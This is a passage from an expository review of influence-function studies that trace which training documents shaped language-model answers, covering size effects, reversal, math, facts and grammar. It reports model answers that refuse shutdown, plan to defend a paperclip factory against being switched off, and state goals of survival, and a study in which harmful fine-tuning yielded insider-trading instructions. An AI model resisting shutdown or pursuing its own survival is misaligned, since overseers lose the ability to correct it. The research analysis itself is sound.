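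Scores were lower in the larger model for every query where Grosse and colleagues printed an example from both models, so the article's lower score doesn't mean that the large model depended less on it than the small model did on its comment. The table gives the documents they chose to print, which were not always the highest-scoring.

| Query | 810 million parameters | Change in probability | 52 billion parameters | Change in probability |
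| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing the trade | Comment with "a race to the bottom" (0.681) | × 1.98 | Article on safe agents (0.126) | + 13% |
| A plan for making paperclips | The word "paper", repeated (0.910) | × 2.48 | Article on machines that hide their abilities (0.075) | + 8% |
| "What are your goals?" | Text about Minecraft servers (0.229) | + 26% | Essay on a robot that disables its off switch (0.088) | + 9% |
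| A joke about Canada's prime minister | Post about the band Nickelback (2.570) | × 13.1 | Satire on Brexit (0.096) | + 10% |
| Arithmetic about selling clips | Legal text on elevator clips (0.411) | + 51% | Explanation of an average (0.081) | + 8% |
| How inflation is measured | Economics notes with the answer (0.122) | + 13% | Economics notes with the answer (0.055) | + 6% |

The larger multipliers are hard to take literally. It seems unlikely that one more blog post about Nickelback would make a long comic answer 13 times as likely, or that one more use of a common cliché like "race to the bottom" would double the chance of a particular refusal of nearly a hundred words. Even if that chance did double, it would still be tiny because the refusal is so long. Scores of this size are probably more useful for ranking documents than for predicting how much adding one would change the probability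 of an answer.

The article on safe agents recommends rewards that keep an agent from doing anything catastrophic, even if this limits what the agent does the rest of the time. The assistant argues for much the same priority in its refusal. But nobody in the article turns down a bad deal, so a model could learn from it how people argue about safe design without becoming reluctant to cause harm.

### When the theme and the wording go together

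In the "paperclips" query, a user asks for a plan to make a large number of paperclips and suggests thinking like a superintelligent agent. The assistant's plan includes defending the factory against any attempt to shut it down. The example comes from a thought experiment, well known among people who worry about AI, in which a machine pursues its goal of making paperclips at everyone else's expense.

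The small model's top five documents were the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times, a guide to configuring servers, notes on ranking search results, a student's list of musical compositions, and a thread of relationship advice. They matched on "paper", "such as", and the hyphens the assistant used as bullet points.

Nearly all of the large model's top documents were about the catastrophic risks of AI, but this query can't show whether they matched on the abstract concept or on the word "paperclip". Many of them discuss the paperclip machine by name, because people who write about this danger use it as an example. Matching on the word alone would therefore find many of the same texts as matching on the concept.

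Three of the large model's top five don't mention paperclips. One, an article on machines that might become self-aware and hide their abilities, is still about the danger of AI. The other two are an interview about abolishing suffering through biology and part of the argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, from a paper by philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book Grosse and colleagues cite for the paperclip example. The model may have linked these two to the query because the same circle of writers is interested in all of these subjects. That link is more abstract than shared wording but isn't quite a shared theme.

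The small model's matches can also be hard to classify. When a user asks the assistant about its goals, it says that it wants to acquire resources, survive and defend itself against hostile agents. The small model's match is a text about Minecraft that tells players to gather resources, survive and defend themselves against hostile players. Grosse and colleagues count this as a match on phrases, and the rest of the text supports that classification because it is about hacking game servers. But the matching sentence expresses almost the same aims as the answer, and a reader might well have called it abstract if it had appeared on the large model's list.

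### Satire, arithmetic and code

Some queries unrelated to values separate wording from theme better. In one, a user claims to have a rare affliction that makes true statements look false, and asks the assistant who is prime minister of Canada. The assistant answers that it is Justin Bieber, who has outlawed hockey in favor of ball-in-a-cup and made Nickelback the official government band. The small model's top 50 documents all contained words from this exchange, such as "Nickelback" or "ball-in-a-cup". The large model's top 50 contained satire on British and American politics, fake news articles and parodies of public figures. The match printed from that list describes the Scottish island of Lewis breaking up into hostile townships after Brexit, and mentions neither Bieber nor Canada. Fifty documents are much better evidence than two or three, and satire has no distinctive vocabulary that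 could explain the result.

To remove surface cues from a code example, the researchers took a standard search algorithm and replaced its informative names with single letters. The small model's match was a text that repeated the letters A, B and C. The large model's third-ranked match was the same algorithm in another programming language, with its ordinary names. The two documents ranked above it contained code for other tasks. The researchers say they printed the third match because it was an interesting case.

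Small models sometimes match on more than wording. For a query about how inflation is measured, even the smallest model's top documents often contained the answer, the Consumer Price Index. A text that states a fact generally shares both words and meaning with a question about it, so factual queries do little to distinguish the models.

Most of the evidence on size comes from examples like these from the smallest and largest models. Grosse and colleagues present them as qualitative observations and don't report how many matches were surface or abstract across all the queries, so it's unclear at what size the change happens or how consistent it is.

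The researchers asked crowdworkers to read six of the top documents for each of seven queries, at several model sizes, and describe how each document related to the query. The workers found most of the documents relevant. One query was about a bullet fired in a world without gravity or air. Five of the large model's six documents for it dealt with physics or ballistics. The sixth was about how photographers use light, and the only connection the worker could suggest was that photographers also take "shots". A smaller model's list included a document about a rowing machine, which shares the word "resistance" with the query, and an article on Bitcoin.

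These judgments are probably somewhat generous. The researchers told workers that the excerpts may have influenced the chatbot and that some connections might be subtle, though they also asked them to flag anything irrelevant. The workers received no randomly chosen documents for comparison. People who expect a connection can find one between almost any two texts, and only such a comparison would show how often this happens.

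### The same queries in Korean and Turkish

Translating a query is a stricter test because it removes most of the phrases the query shares with the training documents. For each model, Grosse and colleagues took the ten English documents that most influenced the shutdown query and the ten that most influenced a query about the composition of water. They then measured how much these documents influenced Korean and Turkish versions of both queries.

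In the smallest model, the English documents had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence grew gradually with size and was clearest in the 52-billion-parameter model. Since the Korean version of the refusal has practically no words in common with a story about Hal, the large model must have used something that the two languages share. (The labels that mark each speaker's turn stayed in English, which could help a document in dialogue form, such as the chatbot script, but would do little for the man in the desert.)

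The small model's English documents may have lost their influence on the translated queries for at least two reasons. They may have influenced the original queries only because they shared English phrases with them. Or the small model may have learned so little Korean and Turkish that no English document would influence a query in those languages, however abstract the connection. The water query suggests that the second reason matters, because documents that state what water is made of are relevant in meaning and still lost their influence in translation. The experiment is therefore better evidence that large models have abstract representations than that small ones lack them. It also covers only two queries, and only one of them expresses an attitude.

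### Where in the network the abstract matches arise

EK-FAC divides each document's influence score among the model's layers. In the largest model, the influence averaged over the top 500 documents for each of 50 queries was spread almost evenly across the layers, but it was less even for particular kinds of query. For memorized quotations and simple facts, the influence was mainly in the upper layers, while for arithmetic, code and translation it was mainly in the middle ones. For role-playing answers, which the researchers say include the shutdown refusal, it was also mostly in the middle layers, with some in the lowest and highest.

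Grosse and colleagues then ranked documents again using only a third of the layers at a time. For the question about the assistant's goals, a management text ranked first with the upper layers because it contains "survive and thrive". An article on fake videos that mentions superintelligence ranked first with the lower layers, and an essay on why a robot sent to fetch coffee would disable its own off switch ranked first with the middle layers. For inflation, the top documents from the lower and upper layers contained "consumer price index", while the one from the middle layers discussed the trade deficit, personal income and consumer confidence without using the phrase.

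This pattern makes sense. The lowest layers work close to the input words and the highest close to the output word, so we would expect the processing that depends least on wording to happen in the middle. Much earlier research computed influence only for the final layer to save effort, and would have missed many abstract matches.

However, influence in the middle layers isn't enough to show that a match is abstract. In the 810-million-parameter model, much of the influence on the shutdown and paperclip queries also came from the middle layers, even though the influential documents matched on "continue existing" and "paper". The layer results also cover only the MLP parameters. The attention layers, which move information between tokens, may show different patterns.

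### How widely the influence is spread

Grosse and colleagues plotted the score distributions of eight queries for the largest model. No document scored above 1, and few scored above 0.1. If the assistant were recalling a few stored passages, we might expect a few documents to have enormous scores. Grosse and colleagues conclude that each answer drew on a great many documents, because any one of these scores could account for only a small part of the learning reflected in the probability of a whole answer.

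The influence was still uneven. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 percent of all positive influence, depending on the query. The researchers call this a very crude measure because it leaves out negative scores. If many of the small scores are noise that would cancel out, counting only the positive ones overstates the influence of the bottom 99 percent, so the true concentration may be higher.

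The highest scores roughly followed a power law, in which documents become rarer by a constant factor each time the score doubles. For the shutdown query, the tail was so heavy that the fitted distribution has an infinite standard deviation, so a longer search can keep finding documents that score well above the highest found so far. The researchers searched only part of the corpus and think they probably missed some more influential documents. The documents about the lonely computer and the man in the desert may therefore not rank first and second in the full corpus.

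Low scores are also poor evidence against recall. The researchers included six famous passages as a check. When the prompt was the first half of the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families, the best match for the second half was a book review that quotes the whole sentence, and it scored 0.009. That means one more copy would make the rest of the sentence less than 1 percent more likely, presumably because the model had already memorized it so well. For a passage from the Gettysburg Address, a text containing the speech scored 0.452, about 50 times as high, although both answers were recall.

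Recall can be identified from the content of the documents. For the famous passages, the top 100 documents all contained near-identical text. The researchers looked for the same pattern behind many of the assistant's ordinary answers, using the word-overlap filter, which is well suited to finding copies, though not abstract matches. They found no clear case in which the assistant had copied a whole sentence, or the flow of ideas in a paragraph, from a training document, though they allow that the model may have memorized text in subtler ways. Wholesale recall therefore looks unlikely for the kind of answers they studied, and the main remaining explanations are surface matching and something more abstract.

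### The order of the words

One of the study's findings fits badly with the idea that large models abstract away from form. For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the influential documents consistently mentioned the office before the name. To test whether this order mattered, Grosse and colleagues reversed it in their documents about an invented president, Zorald Pfaff, which had stayed influential when reworded in other ways. With the name first, the influence fell sharply. The remaining influence did not change when they deleted the office from the sentence, so it came from the name alone, and the model had learned nothing from the reversed sentence about how the name and the office were related. They got the same result with an invented substance called gleem.

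The effect also appeared in translation. The documents that most influenced a translation from English into Mandarin mostly had English text followed by Mandarin. In one example, swapping the order within each pair reduced a document's influence score from 0.116 to 0.030, little more than the 0.020 for a document with only the Mandarin.

The researchers suggest that the model's lower layers begin processing the words it has already read, while its upper layers work out the exact next word. Training on a document that begins with "Zorald Pfaff" would then change how the lower layers represent the name, but answering the question requires the upper layers to produce it. The two sets of layers have separate parameters, so what the model learns in one doesn't carry over to the other.

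The researchers warned that real training might still teach a model both directions. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned models on invented facts stated in one order, and the models then failed to answer questions that required the reverse order. GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. Models could reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt, so the failure was in what they learned from training. These results are a useful check on the attribution method, since experiments with actual training agreed with a surprising pattern in its scores.

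Both sets of experiments used facts or translations, so it isn't known whether attitudes behave the same way. If they do, documents would contribute to the condolence mainly when the trouble comes before the comfort. Even a tender memoir would contribute little if it opened with a friend's gentle words and revealed the death only later. The resulting concept of care could apply across vocabulary and languages but still depend on the usual order of such conversations.

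### Role-play as imitation

Grosse and colleagues treat the shutdown refusal, the paperclip plan and the statement of goals as role-play, in which the assistant speaks as a misaligned AI might. They describe a range of possible explanations. At one end, the model stitches phrases together without regard to meaning. At the other, it simulates a character in psychological detail or plans how that character could get what it wants. In between, it may have learned how certain kinds of agents tend to behave in certain situations without understanding why.

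Their evidence favors the middle of this range. The documents that influenced the large model's answers included fiction about machines that behave like people and articles describing how a dangerous AI would act. A model could learn the behavior from examples in the fiction and from explicit descriptions in the articles. Since the researchers found no near-identical sentences, they conclude that the imitation happens at a high level of abstraction. A model can therefore be imitating documents even when its answers match them only in abstract concepts, so such a match does not by itself show that the model holds the values it expresses.

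The researchers regard the case against planning as weak. If the refusal had come from reasoning that a machine needs to stay on to reach its goals, one might expect documents about complicated plans among the top results, and there were none. But a general ability to plan could come from so many documents that no single one would stand out. The researchers prefer imitation because it is the simpler hypothesis and explains what they saw. Their method also slightly favors imitation, because it cannot represent learning that requires several layers to change together, and an ability to plan might well form that way.

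## Later attribution studies of reasoning, facts and grammar

Grosse and colleagues saw the change from surface to abstract matches in four models from one developer, mostly by reading examples. Later studies examined other models' answers to math problems, factual questions and grammar tests, for which researchers can say in advance what a relevant document would contain. The results suggest that whether matches are surface or abstract depends at least as much on the kind of answer as on the size of the model.

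### Facts and math problems in the same two models

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and worked through 40 math problems step by step. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. The researchers used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens. They divided each score by the answer's negative log-probability to compare long and short answers.

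The researchers then looked for each query's answer in its 500 highest-ranked documents, the top 0.01 percent. They found it for 55 percent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one. For the math problems, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero, even though the researchers also counted answers whose steps were in separate documents. For (7 − 4) × 7, for example, one document containing 7 − 4 = 3 and another containing 3 × 7 = 21 would have been enough. Yet when they searched a random part of the scanned data, they found steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems in documents that had not made the top 500.

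The high-ranking documents for math problems often gave a method instead. For the slope problems, one was a JavaScript function that divides the difference in y by the difference in x, and another was an exam question with the formula as the correct option. Documents with the method, in code or in math, were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope problems in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. These documents share the query's reasoning but not its numbers, so they are abstract matches, although most presumably contain the word "slope".

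If a model learns a method from a document, that document should help with every problem that requires the method. Ruis and colleagues tested this by correlating the scores of all 5 million documents for each pair of queries. In the smaller model, the average correlation was 0.32 between two slope problems and 0.06 between two factual questions. To check whether similar wording explained this, they added control queries that looked like the problems but required no calculation. One control gives the slope of a line as −22, then asks for it. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.05 with those for the real slope problems.

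The layout of an answer also mattered. In the larger model, two slope solutions that differed only in their numbers correlated at 0.89. In the smaller model, two solutions with the same final answer but different line breaks correlated at 0.55. The evidence for a shared method was much weaker for linear equations. In the larger model, 138 of the 190 pairs of slope problems correlated more strongly than any slope problem did with a query of another type, but only 34 of the 190 pairs of linear equations passed a similar test. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the correlations among linear equations were mostly superficial, and note that the model also solved these problems less reliably. So the same model can show signs of a general method on one type of problem and of surface similarity on another.

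Relative to the information in the answer, each document also had less influence on the math answers than on the factual ones, and this influence varied less from query to query. The researchers take this as a sign that the models drew on a more general set of documents for math. In the larger model, however, the top-ranked documents held a slightly greater share of the total influence for math than for facts, the reverse of what we might have expected. This may be noise, since the top document for the slope problem with the most concentrated influence was a page about a lunar eclipse over Kiribati.

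Code was far more common among the influential documents for math than in the training data overall, which could mean that models learn general reasoning from code. But code was also overrepresented for the control queries, which need no reasoning. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025), which applies influence functions to fine-tuning data, gives better evidence of learning across subjects. It reports that math examples improve code reasoning and code examples improve math reasoning, with difficult math and easy code helping most.

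These results are weak evidence on whether matches become more abstract as models grow. The smaller model's top documents contained the factual answers more often, but the larger model was asked more obscure questions, such as when the Beinecke Library opened. The slope problems are a fairer comparison because both models got the same ones, and on these the larger model had slightly more documents that contained the method. In the 2023 study, surface matching was most obvious in the smallest model, and even the smaller model here was about nine times that size.

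### Stating a fact and making the model give it

For a factual answer, the obvious candidates for influence are the documents that state the fact. Chang and colleagues tested this by comparing TrackStar with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and makes no use of the model at all. Apart from a constant factor, the BM25 score of a document D for a query Q is

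BM25(D, Q) = Σ IDF(t) × n / (n + k(1 − b + b × |D| / L))

The sum runs over the words t in the query, and n is the number of times t occurs in the document. IDF(t) is larger for words that few documents contain. |D| is the document's length, L is the average length, and k and b are constants. k is commonly set to 1.2. At that setting, in a document of average length, a word that occurs once contributes 45 percent of its IDF and one that occurs ten times contributes 89 percent, so further repetition adds little. Synonyms of the query words contribute nothing, as with the word-overlap filter of 2023.

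The researchers ran both methods on the same 5,415 facts, first on the Wikipedia sentences and then on the 8-billion-parameter model's full training data. They checked the top ten results for supporting passages and trained the finished model for one step on each result, as in their tests of TrackStar's components.

| Passages searched | Method | Facts with a supporting result in the top ten | Gain in the fact's probability, in percentage points |
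| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 77% | 0.41 |
| Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 50% | 0.90 |
| Full training data | BM25 | 85% | 0.83 |
| Full training data | TrackStar | 52% | 2.11 |

BM25 was better at finding passages that state a fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that make the model more likely to give it. BM25's retrieval errors don't fully explain this difference, because the gain in likelihood was only 0.52 points even when Chang and colleagues trained the model on the Wikipedia sentences that the dataset lists as stating each fact.

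A document that states a fact may have little influence because the model has already learned it, and a document can make an answer more likely without stating it. For example, the model correctly gave "Addis Ababa" to complete a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died, but TrackStar's top passage was a biography of a California professor named Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have predicted the city from the first name. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess. Other results were apparently noise, such as a page about a comics podcast that TrackStar returned for a question about the city where Cadillac was formed.

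The one-step test probably favors TrackStar, because gradient scores approximate the effect of a small update to the finished model. But the distinction would matter for caring answers too, since an essay that says we should comfort the bereaved may do less to make an assistant comfort them than a hundred condolence letters that never state the principle.

Chang and colleagues also compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. As models grew and trained for longer, TrackStar's top passages were more likely to state the fact. This resembles the 2023 finding in that the larger models depended less on loose associations and more on passages whose meaning supports the answer. However, word matching is also best at finding these passages. The larger models' matches may well have shared more words with the query, so for facts, a more relevant match isn't necessarily more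 abstract.

Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, measured how much influence and word matching overlap for answers of all sorts. They ranked 100,000 documents for each of 100 prompts, once by word matching (BM25) and once by influence (EK-FAC). For the model OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists shared 11 documents on average, while chance would produce about one shared document in every ten pairs of lists. When plain gradients replaced EK-FAC, the overlap fell to 1 document. EK-FAC's curvature correction had also brought out shared wording in the 810-million-parameter model in 2023.

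Agreement between the rankings varied widely around the average, from almost complete on some prompts to none on others. So even in a model of this size, shared wording explains the influence on some answers much better than on others. None of the six models had more than 2 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether the overlap shrinks in large ones.

### Learning grammar from indirect evidence

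The clearest evidence of abstract matches in small models comes from grammar. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and tested them on 15 grammatical phenomena. Each test item was a pair of nearly identical sentences, only one of which was grammatical. For example, "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" is correct, but the version ending in "herself" is not. To prefer the correct version, a model has to connect the pronoun with "adults" even though "Victoria" is closer.

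The researchers computed influence on this preference instead of on the probability of a single text. They defined a margin m as the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, and converted it into a loss:

loss = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

A sentence pair contributes to the gradient in proportion to σ(−m), where m is the model's margin between the two sentences. This weight is 0.5 when the model favors neither sentence (m = 0) but only 0.018 when m is 4, so the scores mostly reflect pairs on which the model is uncertain or wrong.

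The researchers used hand-written rules to find direct evidence, meaning training sentences that contain the construction itself. Indirect evidence was the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5 percent of the corpus. For the pronoun example, one of these was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." Its pronoun refers back to a plural subject, but that subject contains no clause like "who left Victoria."

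Most of the influential sentences were indirect evidence. Direct evidence made up a median of 5.7 percent of the top 60,000, and never more than 34.1 percent. The indirect evidence shared little distinctive vocabulary with the test sentences. Its average BM25 score was 1.15 to 1.33 times that of random sentences of similar length and word frequency, and about half that of the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest. The indirect evidence was much more similar to the test sentences in structure. For the 11 phenomena where the researchers could compare structure, it met the structural conditions in their rules at a median of 4.7 times the random rate.

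Dai and colleagues then removed the indirect evidence and retrained each model from the same starting parameters. They tested the models on sentence pairs they had not used to compute influence. For all 15 phenomena in all five models, accuracy fell further than it did after they removed the matched random sentences. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less. So did removing 60,000 sentences of direct evidence for the five phenomena that had that many, though many direct examples may have remained in the data.

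The effect was also specific to each phenomenon. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's evidence lowered that accuracy by 0.3. Related phenomena shared about twice as much evidence as unrelated ones.

Some of the largest losses are hard to interpret because the models already did poorly on those constructions before the removal. Their accuracy on two of them was 55 and 31 percent, when guessing would give 50. The test sentences follow templates, and removal may have changed the models' preferences for those templates more than their grammar. The researchers did not check by hand how many direct examples their rules had missed.

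Even so, a model with a twelfth of the parameters of the smallest one in the 2023 study depended on sentences that matched in structure more than in wording, so small models don't always rely on surface matching. Grammar may be easier to learn abstractly than an assistant's wish to keep running, because every sentence provides some evidence about grammar and few discuss that wish. The studies also used different queries. The grammar study compared sentences that differed by one word, which cancels out much of the influence due to their shared wording. Grosse and colleagues measured influence on the probability of whole answers, including every stock phrase, which may have made all their models look more superficial. That would not explain the difference between their small and large models, which were given the same queries.

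Grammar also shows some sign of a change with scale. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found that for pronouns like "himself", models trained on more text drew more on related constructions and less on the same construction.

### Whether small and large models rank documents alike

If large models learn from more abstract matches than small ones do, the two should rank training documents differently. Ruis and colleagues found this difference between two Cohere models. Across the 36 slope and factual questions that both models answered, their scores for the 5 million documents had an average correlation of 0.02. Even the highest correlation was only 0.19, for a question about the capital of Belgium, to which both models gave exactly the same answer. Ruis and colleagues connect the low correlations to the 2023 finding about scale.

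*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) seems to point the other way. The researchers trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten selections of text and measured the models' losses on six test sets. Selections that helped the small models generally helped the large ones too, even when the small model had used 175 times less compute. The agreement was weaker on two question-answering sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

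But this experiment compared whole bodies of text, and two models can both benefit from Wikipedia while learning from different articles in it. Khaddaj and colleagues found that the most influential individual training examples overlapped across model sizes only in image classifiers. Their largest language model was also slightly smaller than the smallest one Grosse and colleagues studied in 2023, so they did not cover the range in which the change appeared.

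*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares how language models rank individual examples by influence. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B, which belong to the same family, shared 41.5 percent of their highest-ranked examples and 49.5 percent of their lowest-ranked ones. Gemma3-4B, which is between them in size but from another family, showed a different pattern, so a model's design or training may matter as much as its size.

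An overlap of about 40 percent is compatible with a shift toward abstract matches, but it would be evidence of one only if the examples specific to the larger model were more abstract. The near-zero correlation between the Cohere models is also ambiguous. Errors in the curvature estimate could differ between the models and lower the correlation, and irrelevant documents ranked high more often in the larger model. Comparing two models of the same size would show how much disagreement to expect without a difference in scale.

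### From procedures to caring answers

Replying to the bereaved user is more like solving a slope problem than naming the capital of Belgium. No document states the right thing to say to her, but many show someone working out how to help a person in trouble. If the pattern in math carries over, we would expect each of these documents to have a small influence on replies to many different troubles. If the assistant also said how many days of bereavement leave the law allows, a page stating the rule might rank high for that sentence, while stories about neighbors ranked high for the rest.

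*Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of Wikipedia edits made by animal advocates, comes closest of these studies to testing values. For 80 queries about animal welfare, it reports that the ten most influential of 236 training documents were all advocacy edits, in each of five training runs with different data orders. The edits did not have the same influence on general questions about the same subjects. But edits and queries about animal welfare are bound to share vocabulary as well as attitude, so this result can't separate the effects of the two. None of the studies of math, facts or grammar included a query in which anyone needed comfort.

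Researchers could adapt the correlation test from math by taking twenty messages about different troubles and checking whether the same documents influence the replies to all of them. The control could be a message that uses the same words but doesn't call for comfort, such as a request to translate "my father died" for a Spanish class. They would also have to vary the layout of the replies, because assistants' empathic answers tend to follow one template, and a shared layout raises the correlation by itself.

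The paired sentences from grammar would be harder to adapt. "Take all the time you need" and "Take no more time than you need" share most of their words but express different attitudes, so the influence of training data on which one the model is more likely to produce should depend less on stock phrases. But whether a reply is caring depends on who receives it, whereas linguists can say which of two sentences is grammatical, and a formula for slope is either right or wrong. Some grieving people, for example, would rather be told to come back on Monday than to take all the time they need.

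## How far influence scores can be trusted

Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against a local target and never against actual retraining. When people ask whether influence scores are accurate, they may mean any of four questions, and a method can do well on one and badly on another:

- Do the scores match their local target, the small adjustment of the finished model that the damped formula describes?
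- Do they predict how the answer's probability would change if developers retrained the model without the document?
- Do the highest-ranked documents contain whatever taught the model to give the answer?
- Do different attribution methods rank the same documents highest?

The evidence on the local target is fairly good. In models of up to 810 million parameters, EK-FAC's estimates agreed with it about as well as those of the much slower LiSSA. The evidence on the other three questions is weaker, and some errors could make a caring answer look more abstract or more superficial than it is.

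### Predicting the effect of retraining

In 2021, Basu and colleagues called influence functions fragile in deep learning. Grosse and colleagues cite that paper and three later ones for the finding that the estimates are inaccurate for modern neural networks. In 2022, Bae and colleagues divided the inaccuracy into five sources of error. Three of these sources accounted for most of the inaccuracy, and all three arise because a network has no unique best parameters and its training stops before it reaches a minimum. Calculating the curvature more carefully would not remove these errors.

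Bae and colleagues kept the formula but reinterpreted it as an estimate of the local adjustment, which leaves the original question about retraining unanswered.

Retraining is also a noisy standard. Two training runs on the same data produce different models if they start from different random parameters or read the documents in a different order. Researchers call the number that fixes these random choices the seed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) showing that the effect of leaving out one example is highly sensitive to this randomness. Suppose removing one letter lowers the log-probability of the condolence by 0.01 on average, while the log-probability varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5. Researchers would need 5,000 runs with the letter and 5,000 without it to bring the standard error of the difference down to the size of the effect.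 Influence scores also depend on the seed because they describe one finished model. Grosse and colleagues had one model of each size, so their lists can't show how much the top documents would change with another seed.

Leaving out one document at a time can also miss the combined effect of several documents, a problem on which Sindlinger and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues (2024) and Patel and colleagues (2026). If two novels teach a model the same thing about comforting the dying, and either would be enough, removing one changes nothing. Each novel's effect is then zero, and so is the sum, even though removing both would take the ability away. A concept of care probably has a lot of redundant support, since so many documents show one person looking after another. A rare phrase may come from only a handful of documents, each of which could score higher than any document about care. Redundancy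 can therefore make an answer seem to rely more on surface matching than it does.

### Following the training run step by step

Some newer methods avoid the assumption that training reached a minimum. They follow the actual sequence of updates and estimate what would have happened if one document had been missing from one update. If the document z was in the update at step t and training ended at step n, the standard estimate for a query q is

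L(q, θ′) − L(q, θₙ) ≈ ηₜ ∇L(q, θₙ)ᵀ (I − ηₙ₋₁Hₙ₋₁) ⋯ (I − ηₜ₊₁Hₜ₊₁) ∇L(z, θₜ)

Here θ′ is the final parameters without the document, η is the learning rate (the size of each step) and H is the curvature at that step. Leaving out the document first shifts the parameters by ηₜ times its gradient. Each later update multiplies the shift by one of the factors in parentheses, which shrinks it in directions of high curvature. Multiplying the remaining shift by the query's gradient gives the estimated change in loss. Because the rest of the run stays fixed, researchers can check the estimate by repeating the run without the document, and they don't need to average over seeds.

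Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* and found a large error in the usual formula. The formula assumes that each training step is proportional to the current gradient, but developers nearly always use the AdamW algorithm, which also uses averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. A missing document therefore affects several later steps directly. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula for AdamW and measured the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects. For GPT-2, further trained on Wikipedia text, the correlation was 0.37 to 0.48 with the old formula and 0.73 to 0.84 with the new one, depending on the learning rate. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions, the new formula raised the correlation from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate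 but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest.

Most of the remaining error came from treating each update as linear. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the missing document and the end of training. Pretraining usually uses higher learning rates and far more steps than these experiments, so we expect these estimates to be worst for documents a model reads early in pretraining. Deng and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, which uses only the finished model, not the training steps that produced it.

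Fine-tuned models add another complication because they start with what the base model learned. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, argue that this prior knowledge distorts the scores of fine-tuning examples, and that the scores also shift as training continues. They subtract the base model's score for each example and average the scores from several stages of fine-tuning. When they used this method to trace a model's false statements to the training examples responsible, a relevant example outranked an irrelevant one about 92 percent of the time on average.

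### Harmful examples that the scores missed

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, report much worse results. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on 20 harmful requests with harmful answers and 230 harmless instructions. Afterward, both models gave harmful answers to about 90 percent of new harmful requests. The rate was below 1 percent before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, so the harmful examples caused the change.

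The influence scores mostly failed to find the harmful training examples. Li and colleagues took harmful answers from the fine-tuned models and checked whether the highest-ranked training example was a harmful one. It was in 0.1 to 7.3 percent of cases for Llama, depending on the method, and in 10 to 21 percent for Mistral. Guessing would be right 8 percent of the time. A much simpler method, which ranks examples by how similar the model's internal activations are, was right at least 96 percent of the time. When half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, the influence methods were right 82 to 95 percent of the time, so an easy test can make them look much more reliable than they are.

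In the paper's example, a model explains how to commit insider trading. One influence method traced the answer to advice on recycling paper, and two others traced it to an explanation of linear regression. The activation method traced it to instructions for stealing someone's identity. That match is more sensible, but it begins with the same words as the query ("Give step-by-step instructions") and shares phrases with the answer. Part of the activation method's success may therefore come from wording and format.

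The results also depended on the task. When the models had to name which of five emotions a sentence expressed, the top example expressed the right emotion only 27 to 44 percent of the time. For simple arithmetic problems, the top example involved the right kind of calculation at least 94 percent of the time, even without a curvature correction. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on only the examples that each method ranked highest. For emotions, the influence methods selected worse training sets than the activation method, while for arithmetic all the sets worked about as well as the full data. Li and colleagues suggest that earlier reports of success probably reflected the particular cases studied.

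Li and colleagues offer three explanations of unequal strength. One is that the damping cancels the curvature correction. If the curvature is close to zero in nearly all directions, the damping outweighs it and the calculation is nearly the same as a plain dot product, which would explain why LiSSA and the dot product gave almost identical results. But the argument requires low curvature in the directions that matter for the query, and gradients tend to lie in the few directions where the curvature is high.

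Their second explanation is that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. The accuracy of the influence methods went up and down as training continued, while the activation method stayed accurate.

Third, a model's parameters can change without its behavior changing. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved the Llama model's parameters as far as fine-tuning on harmless ones did (0.13), but only the harmful examples changed its behavior. This is weak evidence against influence scores, because the formula uses the shift's direction as well as its size, and two shifts of the same size can affect an answer very differently.

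Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC or pretraining documents, and other researchers have since used influence scores to filter fine-tuning data successfully. Li and colleagues' results still show that a plausible method can miss the examples responsible for a behavior, even among only 250 candidates.

### Recovering sentences that researchers removed

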